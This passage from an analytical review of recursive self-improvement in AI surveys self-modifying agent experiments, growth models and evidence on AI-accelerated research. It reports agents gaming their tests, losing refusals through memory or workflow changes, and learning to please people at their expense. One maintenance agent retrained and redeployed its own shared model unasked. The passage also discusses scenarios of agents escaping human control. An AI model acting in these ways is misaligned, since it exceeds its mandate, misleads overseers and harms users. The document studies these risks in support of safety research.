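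Yudkowsky also argues that a perfect smile detector would not be enough. A weak machine could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once superintelligent, it could surgically fix people's faces in permanent smiles. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) extends this objection from smiles to happiness. A machine told to maximise human pleasure might alter our brains so that we felt intense pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. A machine told to satisfy our desires might change them if that were easier than fulfilling them.

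Hibbard had already revised the proposal in 2004. In the new version, one set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's ability to recognise people and their happiness, based on whether the people it currently recognised agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as the reward. This answers the worry that the recogniser would be fixed early in the machine's development, because people could correct it later. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, and argued that the machine would mass-produce whatever it classified as people saying that they were happy. The revision is also partly circular, because the machine's classification of who counts as a person determines who may correct that classification.

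By 2011, Hibbard had accepted Ring and Orseau's argument that reinforcement-learning agents would delude themselves, and had moved on to model-based utility functions. Hibbard proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent would not choose to modify its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that at least one optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged, whereas their own theorem covers all optimal policies. Model-based utility functions could stop a machine from being satisfied with faked images of happy people, but designers would still have to define "happy" and "person" by supplying descriptions, pictures or recordings for the machine to match against its model of the world.

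Hibbard was right that a superintelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a human face, and that one flawed neural network doesn't discredit a whole framework. Yudkowsky showed that this ability isn't enough, because a machine can know exactly what its designers meant and still have a reward that measures something else. Neither showed how likely a machine was to fill the galaxy with smiley faces, which would depend on how that particular machine generalised from its training. Their dispute included no experiments. Ando's external utility oracle would face the same difficulty, since someone would have to teach it what benefits society before the agent had invented the goals it was supposed to judge.

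## What self-modifying agents have done in experiments

Agents that rewrite parts of themselves now exist, unlike the machines Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about, and researchers have measured what they do. In the main experiments, scores on outside tests guide the changes, and nothing in the agent functions as an emotion. Emotion2Skill is a rare exception, and it found a small gain from emotion-guided revision. The main experiments are therefore evidence about self-modification alone, and do not show whether an emotion-like signal would guide it better or worse.

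### Agents that rewrite their own code

Several of these systems are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real programs, so its successors test changes instead.

*Gödel Agent* describes a Python program that reads its own code from memory and replaces parts of it while running. At each step, a language model chooses whether to inspect the code, test the agent's current problem-solving method, rewrite the code or start another round. The agent can rewrite the routine that makes these choices, but the model's weights stay fixed. The agent receives its score on a set of practice questions and chooses whether to continue, change direction or go back to an earlier version.

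The researchers ran the agent on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model, and tested the resulting agent on new questions. The table compares that agent with the step-by-step prompting it started from and with Meta Agent Search, which uses a fixed procedure to look for better agents.

| Test | Starting method | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
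| Mathematics in several languages | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Only the lead in mathematics is large. On the last two tests, the difference from Meta Agent Search is well within the margin of error. When the researchers removed all restrictions, the mathematics score rose to 90.6, mainly because the agent started asking stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. The household robot could similarly break fewer glasses by asking its owner to wash them. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what the score was meant to measure.

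Gödel Agent's edits often made it worse. In 100 trials on the mathematics test, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended below the starting level. Four trials stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the routine it used to improve itself. Ando's lemma that every rewrite makes an agent more capable would rule out all of these outcomes. Gödel Agent has a different design, so its failures don't refute the lemma, but they show how strong a claim the lemma is. Recovery depended heavily on a mechanism, supplied by the designers, that catches errors and passes them to the next step. Without it, the mathematics score fell from 64.2 to 49.4.

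*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports that an agent with basic coding tools, by editing itself, increased the share of problems it solved from 17% to 53% on a random sample from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps a population of coding agents instead of a single line of descent. An agent produces a modified copy of itself, the system scores the copy on programming tasks, and successful copies go into an archive. Any archived copy can become the parent of later ones, so a mediocre version may still lead to a good one. *Hyperagents*, which extends the system, reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on 50 practice tasks rose from 14% to 38% over 80 rounds. On the full benchmark, where most tasks were new to it, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine also sometimes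 raised its score without solving the underlying problem.

Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so as the system gets better at programming, it can also get better at improving itself. An agent whose job was writing poetry would not get better at rewriting itself by writing better poems. The system's designers wrote the step that reads past results and decides what to improve next, and the agent can't change that step.

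### An agent that edits its way of improving

*Hyperagents* removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a *task agent* that does the work and a *meta agent* that rewrites both the task agent and itself. At first, the meta agent gets little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. In the main experiments, it cannot change the language model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, or the rule for choosing parents from the archive. That rule favours versions that score well and have few working offspring.

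The researchers tried the system on two jobs besides programming. In one, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised by writing rewards for walking, and in the final test it had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians over five runs.

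| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement, because the initial agent scored 0 for not giving its answers in the required format, and a version that accepted almost every paper was right 49% of the time. The lead over the hand-customised system is not statistically significant. The table shows that the system made much less progress when the researchers kept the meta agent fixed or removed the archive. In the robot task, hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the hand-customised system often got no further than rewards that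 made it stand tall.

Some of the changes affected how the agent kept track of itself. It wrote a performance tracker that recorded each version's score and subtracted the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five. It also kept notes for later versions. In one, it recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. When version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the agent blamed an overcorrection in the previous version and wrote explicit criteria for rejection.

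This is metacognition in Liu and van der Schaar's sense, since the agent took over some of the planning and evaluation that designers usually do. The agent also wrote code that recommended fundamental changes when many rounds remained and cautious ones when few did. This code resembles a modulator because it affected how boldly the agent edited itself but did not change the standard of success. But both the tracker and the notes relied on scores from outside the agent, and an agent that had to estimate its own scores could have filled the same notes with mistakes.

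The researchers tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements by moving it to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds.

| Carried over from the earlier jobs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

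Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that it had learned something general about making improvements. But it may have learned to improve faster at the start rather than to reach better final results. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 with the inherited agents and 0.610 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, their rules seemed to beat random choice but not the rule people had written, though neither difference was significant.

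Other systems also change the model's weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a model writes its own training examples and can set some of the training options. Training on these examples updates its weights, so the changes last. *SIA-W* first improves the code around the model and then trains the weights on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying criminal charges, doing both scored 16 percentage points higher than changing the code alone.

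### A maintenance agent that replaced its own model

The designers of all these systems wanted them to modify themselves. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported an agent that modified itself during routine maintenance. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a set-up in which one copy of a model with downloadable weights powered a coding agent, and another copy powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same stored weights.

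The application was supposed to translate ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented, but it initially got every test query wrong. Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new model.

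The coding agent concluded that the model it shared with the application caused the problem, so it trained that model further and put the new version into service. From then on, the application and all future copies of the agent ran on the retrained model. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

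Irregular showed that the new model could absorb sensitive information during retraining and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Every service and agent that used the shared weights inherited these unwanted changes.

An invented language and readily available training tools made retraining an attractive choice, so the study provides little evidence of how often agents would do this in an ordinary company. The agent changed itself while repairing an application because the two shared a model, and there is no sign that it had a goal of improving itself. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a designer who looks only for agents with such a goal would miss this kind of change. If the household robot and its owner's recipe app ran on the same model, a request to fix the app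 could change how the robot handles glasses.

### Loss of safety during self-modification

An agent can also become less safe while improving at its job. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this *misevolution* and looks for it in agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the steps an agent follows to complete a task).

Two of their experiments used requests for harmful code. In the first, a coding agent solved software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then put those summaries in its prompt and gave it the harmful requests. In the second, a search procedure optimised an agent's workflow for ordinary programming. The last column shows the effect of a simple remedy, a reminder to treat memories as references rather than rules, or to pay attention to safety.

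| Measure | Original agent | After the changes | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent in the memory experiment kept the same weights, so notes about ordinary programming alone removed almost half of its refusals. Notes are the shallowest thing an agent can change, which confirms that the depth of a change is a poor guide to its effects. The agent's own experience may not have been responsible, since any long text about solving programming tasks might make a model more inclined to comply. A comparison with notes from another source would settle this.

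The optimised workflow also looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task, then combined them or chose among them. In one case, it selected a program that fully communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate this, apparently because the first was more detailed. Detail usually makes a program better, and the search had no score that penalised it in this case.

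An agent can also learn from its memory to please people at their expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases that each gave an agent records of past actions that had earned good feedback, then a new request for which the same kind of action would be wrong. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Seven leading models behaved badly in an average of 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them. Because the researchers designed the records to mislead, these figures do not show how often agents would behave this way in normal use.

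In a more natural test, an agent handled 100 simulated customer-service conversations. It behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By the 60th conversation, it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety collapsed. A signal that rises with success would have given no warning, because the agent was doing well by that measure. EG-MRSI's success memory, for example, accumulates past outside rewards, so it would have risen.

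Safety declined gradually when agents trained their own weights. Shao and colleagues tested two small models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training on tasks the models had set themselves. The models became less safe even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, and additional safety training restored only a little of the lost safety. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its failures, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

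The agents also did little to check new tools for safety. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best-performing model refused 7.3% of the projects. When it was explicitly told to check for safety, it refused 69%, so a large part of the problem was that it hadn't been checking the code.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at keeping their refusals. But the underlying cause is likely to persist. An agent can lose a refusal and still pass an acceptance gate that measures only how well it programs.

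### How strong the evidence of recursion is

A self-modifying agent may get better at its work without getting better at improving itself. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how well studies distinguish these two kinds of improvement. They searched for papers up to October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement and found 114 that reported building and testing a self-improving system. Of these, 90 described their systems as recursive self-improvement.

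| Evidence | Studies that report it |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 54 of 90 |
| At least two evaluated runs of the whole process | 20 of 90 |
| A fair comparison of earlier and later improvers | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver |

Evaluating rewrites on fresh tasks matters because choosing them by their test scores creates the same bias as choosing them by confidence. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the household robot tries 99 rewrites that make no difference, and keeps each one that beats its best score so far, it will accept about four of them through random variation alone. The final version will seem better than the original by about 2.5 times the typical error in a test.

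Some self-modifying agents have improved less than their test results suggested. Chen and colleagues describe a robot-control study in which changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test counted an object as reached once the arm came within a certain distance, and the agent had learned to stop exactly at that distance. In another study, a programming agent's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the tasks used to develop it, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of new tasks.

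A real gain on new tasks can depend on how easy the agent's faults are to fix, so it does not show that the improver got better. If one version of the robot drops every glass because its gripper is worn, and another because of a simple programming error, any improver might gain 10 points with the first and 80 with the second. A later improver given the second version would then appear far superior to an earlier one given the first, even if the two improvers were equally good.

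Chen and colleagues ask for a *swap test*. The researcher makes two identical copies of a system, has the earlier improver work on one and the later improver on the other with the same resources, and then tests the results. MetaRSI passed this test. Its updated improver added 7.2 points to one copy, and the original added 4.9 to the other. Other results are less encouraging. STOP's self-improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5, and a swap test of another system, AIDE², ended with nearly equal scores, 0.780 and 0.782.

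The audit did not count *Hyperagents* as a success because the transfer experiment it examined moved both the task agent and the meta agent. The November 2026 version, which came out after the audit's cut-off date, adds a run that transfers only the meta agent, which seems to answer the objection. One weakness remains, since each agent had 50 rounds but an evolved meta agent could use more computation in each round.

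The results may be somewhat worse than the table suggests. An AI assistant did most of the coding of the papers, and the people who checked a random sample were stricter. By their count, 45% of the studies that described themselves as recursive self-improvement used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% evaluated repeated runs. Some of the untested improvers may well have become better, however. The evidence supports modest gains in the ability to improve, in a few systems, over one or a few generations. To show that these gains compound, later swap tests would have to find growing advantages, and *Hyperagents* explicitly does not claim to have established self-accelerating improvement.

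### Which feedback supports improvement

All these systems depend on feedback about whether a change was good. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks such feedback in four levels of reliability. The table applies these levels to the household robot.

| Feedback, strongest first | Example for the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof that the planned path never hits the table | Few questions have such proofs |
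| Running and testing | A count of glasses that reach the rack whole | Tests leave things out, and agents can game them |
| Learned judge | A neural network that rates videos of each grasp | The judge has its own errors |
| The agent's own assessment | The robot's confidence in its grip | The robot's errors affect the assessment too |

The survey describes a qualitative pattern in which self-improvement has been strongest where feedback was most reliable. Some experimental evidence supports this. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, as the models increasingly rephrased what they had already written. A single verification step in the third round led the models to add new information again.

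The survey cites research on models that learn from their own judgements, in which rewards tied to confidence favoured the mistakes the model was most sure of. Learned judges can fail in a similar way. Chen and colleagues describe a model whose own judge accepted 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so checking answers with another AI was not a reliable safeguard.

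Most of the self-improving systems that researchers have built improve against targets that a machine can check. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, which introduces MetaRSI, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields and ranked the fields by how easily someone can verify the work. Of these loops, 53 used an automatic test, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result as the check. Eight fields had no loop.

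Differences in model ability do not seem to explain why self-improvement has worked mostly in certain fields. Models answer questions about economics, medicine, law, history and philosophy about as well as questions in fields where self-improvement has worked, but those five fields have only one narrow self-improvement loop among them. When Tan and colleagues controlled for how well models did on such questions, ease of verification still predicted the number of loops. This is a correlation, and researchers may prefer to work where testing is easy, so it does not show that self-improvement must fail in other fields.

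### Self-appraisal as feedback

An agent that judges its changes by its own appraisal relies on the weakest kind of feedback in this ranking. EG-MRSI relies on its own appraisal only partly. Its error term and its estimate of predictive information compare forecasts with real outcomes, so they provide an external check. Confidence and novelty describe the agent's own forecasts, and confidence has the largest weight in the reward.

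Even the error term measures prediction accuracy rather than success. A robot that expects to drop every glass, and does, has an error of zero. If it is also sure of its forecasts, it gets the reward for being confident and accurate, which is 26.7 in a familiar kitchen. The broken glasses affect only the outside reward, which has a weight of 0.1.

The experiments suggest that emotion-like signals are safer when they influence when an agent looks for changes and what it tries, while outside tests determine which changes it keeps. Hyperagents worked roughly this way when they tracked their progress and became more cautious towards the end of a run. If low confidence made the household robot practise at night, but it could keep a new grip only if it broke fewer glasses, a mistaken emotion would waste a night without installing a worse grip. The tests would have to measure everything the owner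 cares about, since the coding agents lost their refusals when refusals weren't scored.

Letting the appraisal approve changes would probably slow real improvement, as the Mirror Loop result suggests, but the agent would still change. It could keep accepting rewrites that raised its confidence while losing useful abilities or safety habits, and its own signal would indicate progress throughout. Researchers could test whether emotion-like signals help at all in the safer role by running the same agent with and without them, under the same outside tests and budget. Adding a swap test would show whether the signals also made the agent better at making improvements.

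## The argument that emotion-driven self-improvement escapes human control

Self-editing agents have so far made modest gains, within limits that people set. The worry is that a later agent, driven by something like curiosity or ambition, would escape human control, that is, keep changing itself after the people responsible for it wanted it to stop. The argument for this has five premises, and only two depend on emotion.

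| Premise | In the household robot | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The drive to improve is never satisfied | More confidence and novelty always bring more reward | Emotion-driven agents |
| The agent's own signal decides when it changes | It starts a rewrite when its appraisal prompts one, not when its owner asks | Emotion-driven agents |
| Changes reach the machinery that makes changes | It rewrites the routine that writes its rewrites | Any recursive improver |
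| Gains compound | Each rewrite makes the next one larger or quicker | Any recursive improver |
| Overseers cannot check or stop the process in time | It rewrites itself hourly, so it is 168 versions further on at each weekly inspection | Any recursive improver |

One premise can be true while another is false. A robot with an endless drive to improve might be bad at improving, and a robot that improved very fast would still be under control if its owner could always see what it was doing and switch it off.

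### Endless drives and self-chosen timing

Whether a drive can be satisfied depends on its formula, even if the drive is called an emotion. EG-MRSI's basic reward has a maximum but no set point at which the drive would be satisfied, and the agent can collect the reward again at every step.

An endless drive does not necessarily lead a robot to improve itself. A robot whose reward is already at the maximum gains nothing from rewriting itself, except perhaps a better chance of staying there. Below the maximum, it might get more reward from visiting an unfamiliar kitchen than from changing how it learns.

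An agent without emotions can also have reasons to improve. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) notes that Omohundro's analysis covers advanced goal-seeking systems in general. A robot whose only goal is to keep glasses intact has a reason to get better at it, though that reason weakens as the robot approaches perfection. Raising its success rate from 70% to 90% saves 20 more glasses in every 100, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% saves less than one.

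The premise about timing fits EG-MRSI better, because the agent's own estimate of its information triggers its rewrites and no person has to approve them. But if an outside test decides which rewrites the robot keeps, its emotions affect only the timing of the rewrites. An agent can also change itself unexpectedly without an inner trigger. The maintenance agent that Irregular studied retrained its own model because someone asked it to fix an application.

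### How far the changes reach

Few existing agents satisfy the third premise. *MetaRSI / RSI2* found that most improve themselves by a fixed method, and Ando's equations also fix the method. The method's limits then limit how far the agent can improve. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine* credits *Hyperagents* with observing that adding another level on top only moves the bottleneck up to that level.

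AI companies come closer to satisfying this premise than any single agent does. In a company, the whole research operation makes the changes, and AI already does much of its work. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its software, and that the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

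Other measures are closer to research itself. On an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

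The motivation for this work comes from researchers, investors and competition between companies, not from artificial emotion, and people decide when to build the next model. The rest of the argument could therefore hold without the two premises about emotion, as long as people's motivation is equally persistent.

### Good's argument and a model of growth

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument that gains would compound. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument at length before criticising how people use it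 today.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because Good did not establish how much better each machine would be or how long its design would take. Progress could almost stop even if every machine designed a better one. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better, but every design takes twice as long as the one before. After ten generations, the newest machine is 2.6 times as good as the first, and the next design will take 1,024 times as long as the first design did.

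A simple equation separates the possibilities. Let $C$ be the agent's ability, starting at 1, and let ability determine the speed of further growth:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C^p$$

The exponent $p$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If ability doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 1.4 with $p = 0.5$, 2 with $p = 1$ and 2.8 with $p = 1.5$.

| $p$ | Solution | $C$ at $t = 1$ | $C$ at $t = 1.9$ | Time to reach 100 |
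|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1 + t/2)^2$ | 2.25 | 3.8 | 18 |
| 1 | $e^t$ | 2.7 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | $1/(1 - t/2)^2$ | 4 | 400 | 1.8 |

With $p = 0.5$, growth is quadratic and each doubling takes longer than the last. With $p = 1$, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. With $p = 1.5$, the first doubling takes 0.59 units and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 2 units of time, so $C$ becomes infinite at $t = 2$.

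An agent's ability cannot actually become infinite. *From AGI to ASI* points out that in natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before that point and bend the curve into an S shape. This is only partly reassuring, because the limit might be very high. If ability could never exceed 100, an agent with $p = 1.5$ might still get most of the way there before an agent with $p = 0.5$ had quadrupled its ability.

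The three curves are also nearly identical at the start. At $t = 0.1$, $C$ is 1.103, 1.105 or 1.108. Someone who measured ability with an error of 1% could not tell which kind of growth was under way.

### What sets the exponent

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks the exponent into parts that researchers can try to measure. It starts from algorithmic efficiency $A$, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given ability. With staff and computing power held constant, the exponent for growth in $A$ is

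$$p = \varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\;\varepsilon_{C, A}$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones, $\dot A$. The second covers their indirect effect, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up discovery.

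Suppose the direct effect is 0.4. If a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, then $p$ is $0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 1.4%, $p$ is 1.1 and growth accelerates. In practice $p$ would keep changing, mainly for three reasons.

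Researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If AI multiplies the number of ideas but not the number of chips, ideas have to wait to be tested. More capable AI also earns money that buys more chips, but this loop is slower.

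Some experiments take a minimum amount of time, however clever the researcher is. If each round of the household robot's self-improvement takes one hour of planning and nine hours of practice with real glasses, instant planning would make the rounds only 11% faster.

Self-improvement can get harder as it proceeds, because the easiest improvements usually come first and some have a ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, sustaining growth has required more and more researchers, because past discoveries have not sped up new ones enough.

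*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* combines these influences in a single ratio:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a gain in ability raises research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains amplify from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. With $a = 4$, $\chi = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2. If each cycle lasts six months, the effect of a gain can double at most once every six months, however many researchers or chips a company adds. If problems become three times as hard ($\sigma = 3$), $\mathcal{R}$ drops to 0.67 and the amplification ends, at least until a breakthrough opens up easier problems.

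A group can also sustain amplification that no member could sustain alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two rival laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.2 more in total, even though neither laboratory would reach 1 alone. If household robots shared their rewrites, an owner who checked only one robot could miss amplification across the group.

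### How much AI has accelerated AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) estimates how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and finds that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity after the index had risen by 16 points, which is about 9% per point, since $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. That figure is probably too high, and it is still below 15%. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones.

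Two months later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. A small METR team studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

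METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic would now be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

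If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) works out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. To double it through algorithms alone, discoveries must come perhaps two to three times as fast.
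2. Discoveries depend on research labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes a still larger boost, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times, which is consistent with the calculation. The bottlenecks in that calculation are strong enough that ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress.

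A doubled pace does not prove that gains compound, because a one-time improvement in research tools could also double it. In the model in *Recursive Criticality*, rapid progress need not be self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising from one generation of AI models to the next, after allowing for growth in staff and computing power.

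### The sceptical view

The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. The fourth gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows that AI might rapidly get better at the tasks that improve AI while progress elsewhere stays slow.

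Salvaggio doubts that the recent gains will lead to runaway self-improvement. METR relied heavily on tests whose answers a program can check, and companies train models directly on such tasks. Getting better at them doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities that research requires. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The agents could not see the papers, and each paper's authors then graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest, and kept pursuing approaches that were plainly not working.

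The experiment is good evidence that the agents could not yet do open-ended research alone, but the models it used date from the summer or earlier. Anthropic's staff also still supervise and direct Claude, so the company's research can speed up even if Claude is a poor judge of which questions to pursue. How much it can speed up depends on how much of the work needs that judgement.

Salvaggio also compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone that picks up its own speaker and turns the sound into noise. The comparison supports part of the argument it is meant to oppose, because this kind of feedback is also runaway growth, though what grows is unwanted noise. It fits an agent that approves its own rewrites based on its confidence, but it fits AI companies less well because their researchers keep adding new problems, data and tests from outside.

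### Forecasts

Forecasts of automated AI research differ widely, partly because they concern different questions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports the first three in the table. Two of them come from *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study that surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Mowshowitz quotes Todd's forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

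| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | August 2025 | 20% chance (median) that effective compute will grow three times as fast by 2029 |
| Superforecasters | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor without people |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year |
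| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds in the simplest way |

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that it grows about tenfold a year, so tripling the growth rate would make it grow about a thousandfold a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is well below that.

Cotra's entry is an extrapolation, not a probability, and a small change in $p$ would alter it greatly. In the growth model, ability becomes infinite at $t = 1/(p-1)$, which is 2 for $p = 1.5$ and 10 for $p = 1.1$. For $p = 1$, it never becomes infinite. But recent forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

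### Whether people could check the process in time

To keep control, overseers have to notice a change, understand it and act before many more follow. This can be slow even when they have unusually good access. On November 5, 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, so nearly four months later it was still unclear whether they had. If the pace of progress has doubled, those four months brought as much progress as eight months did before.

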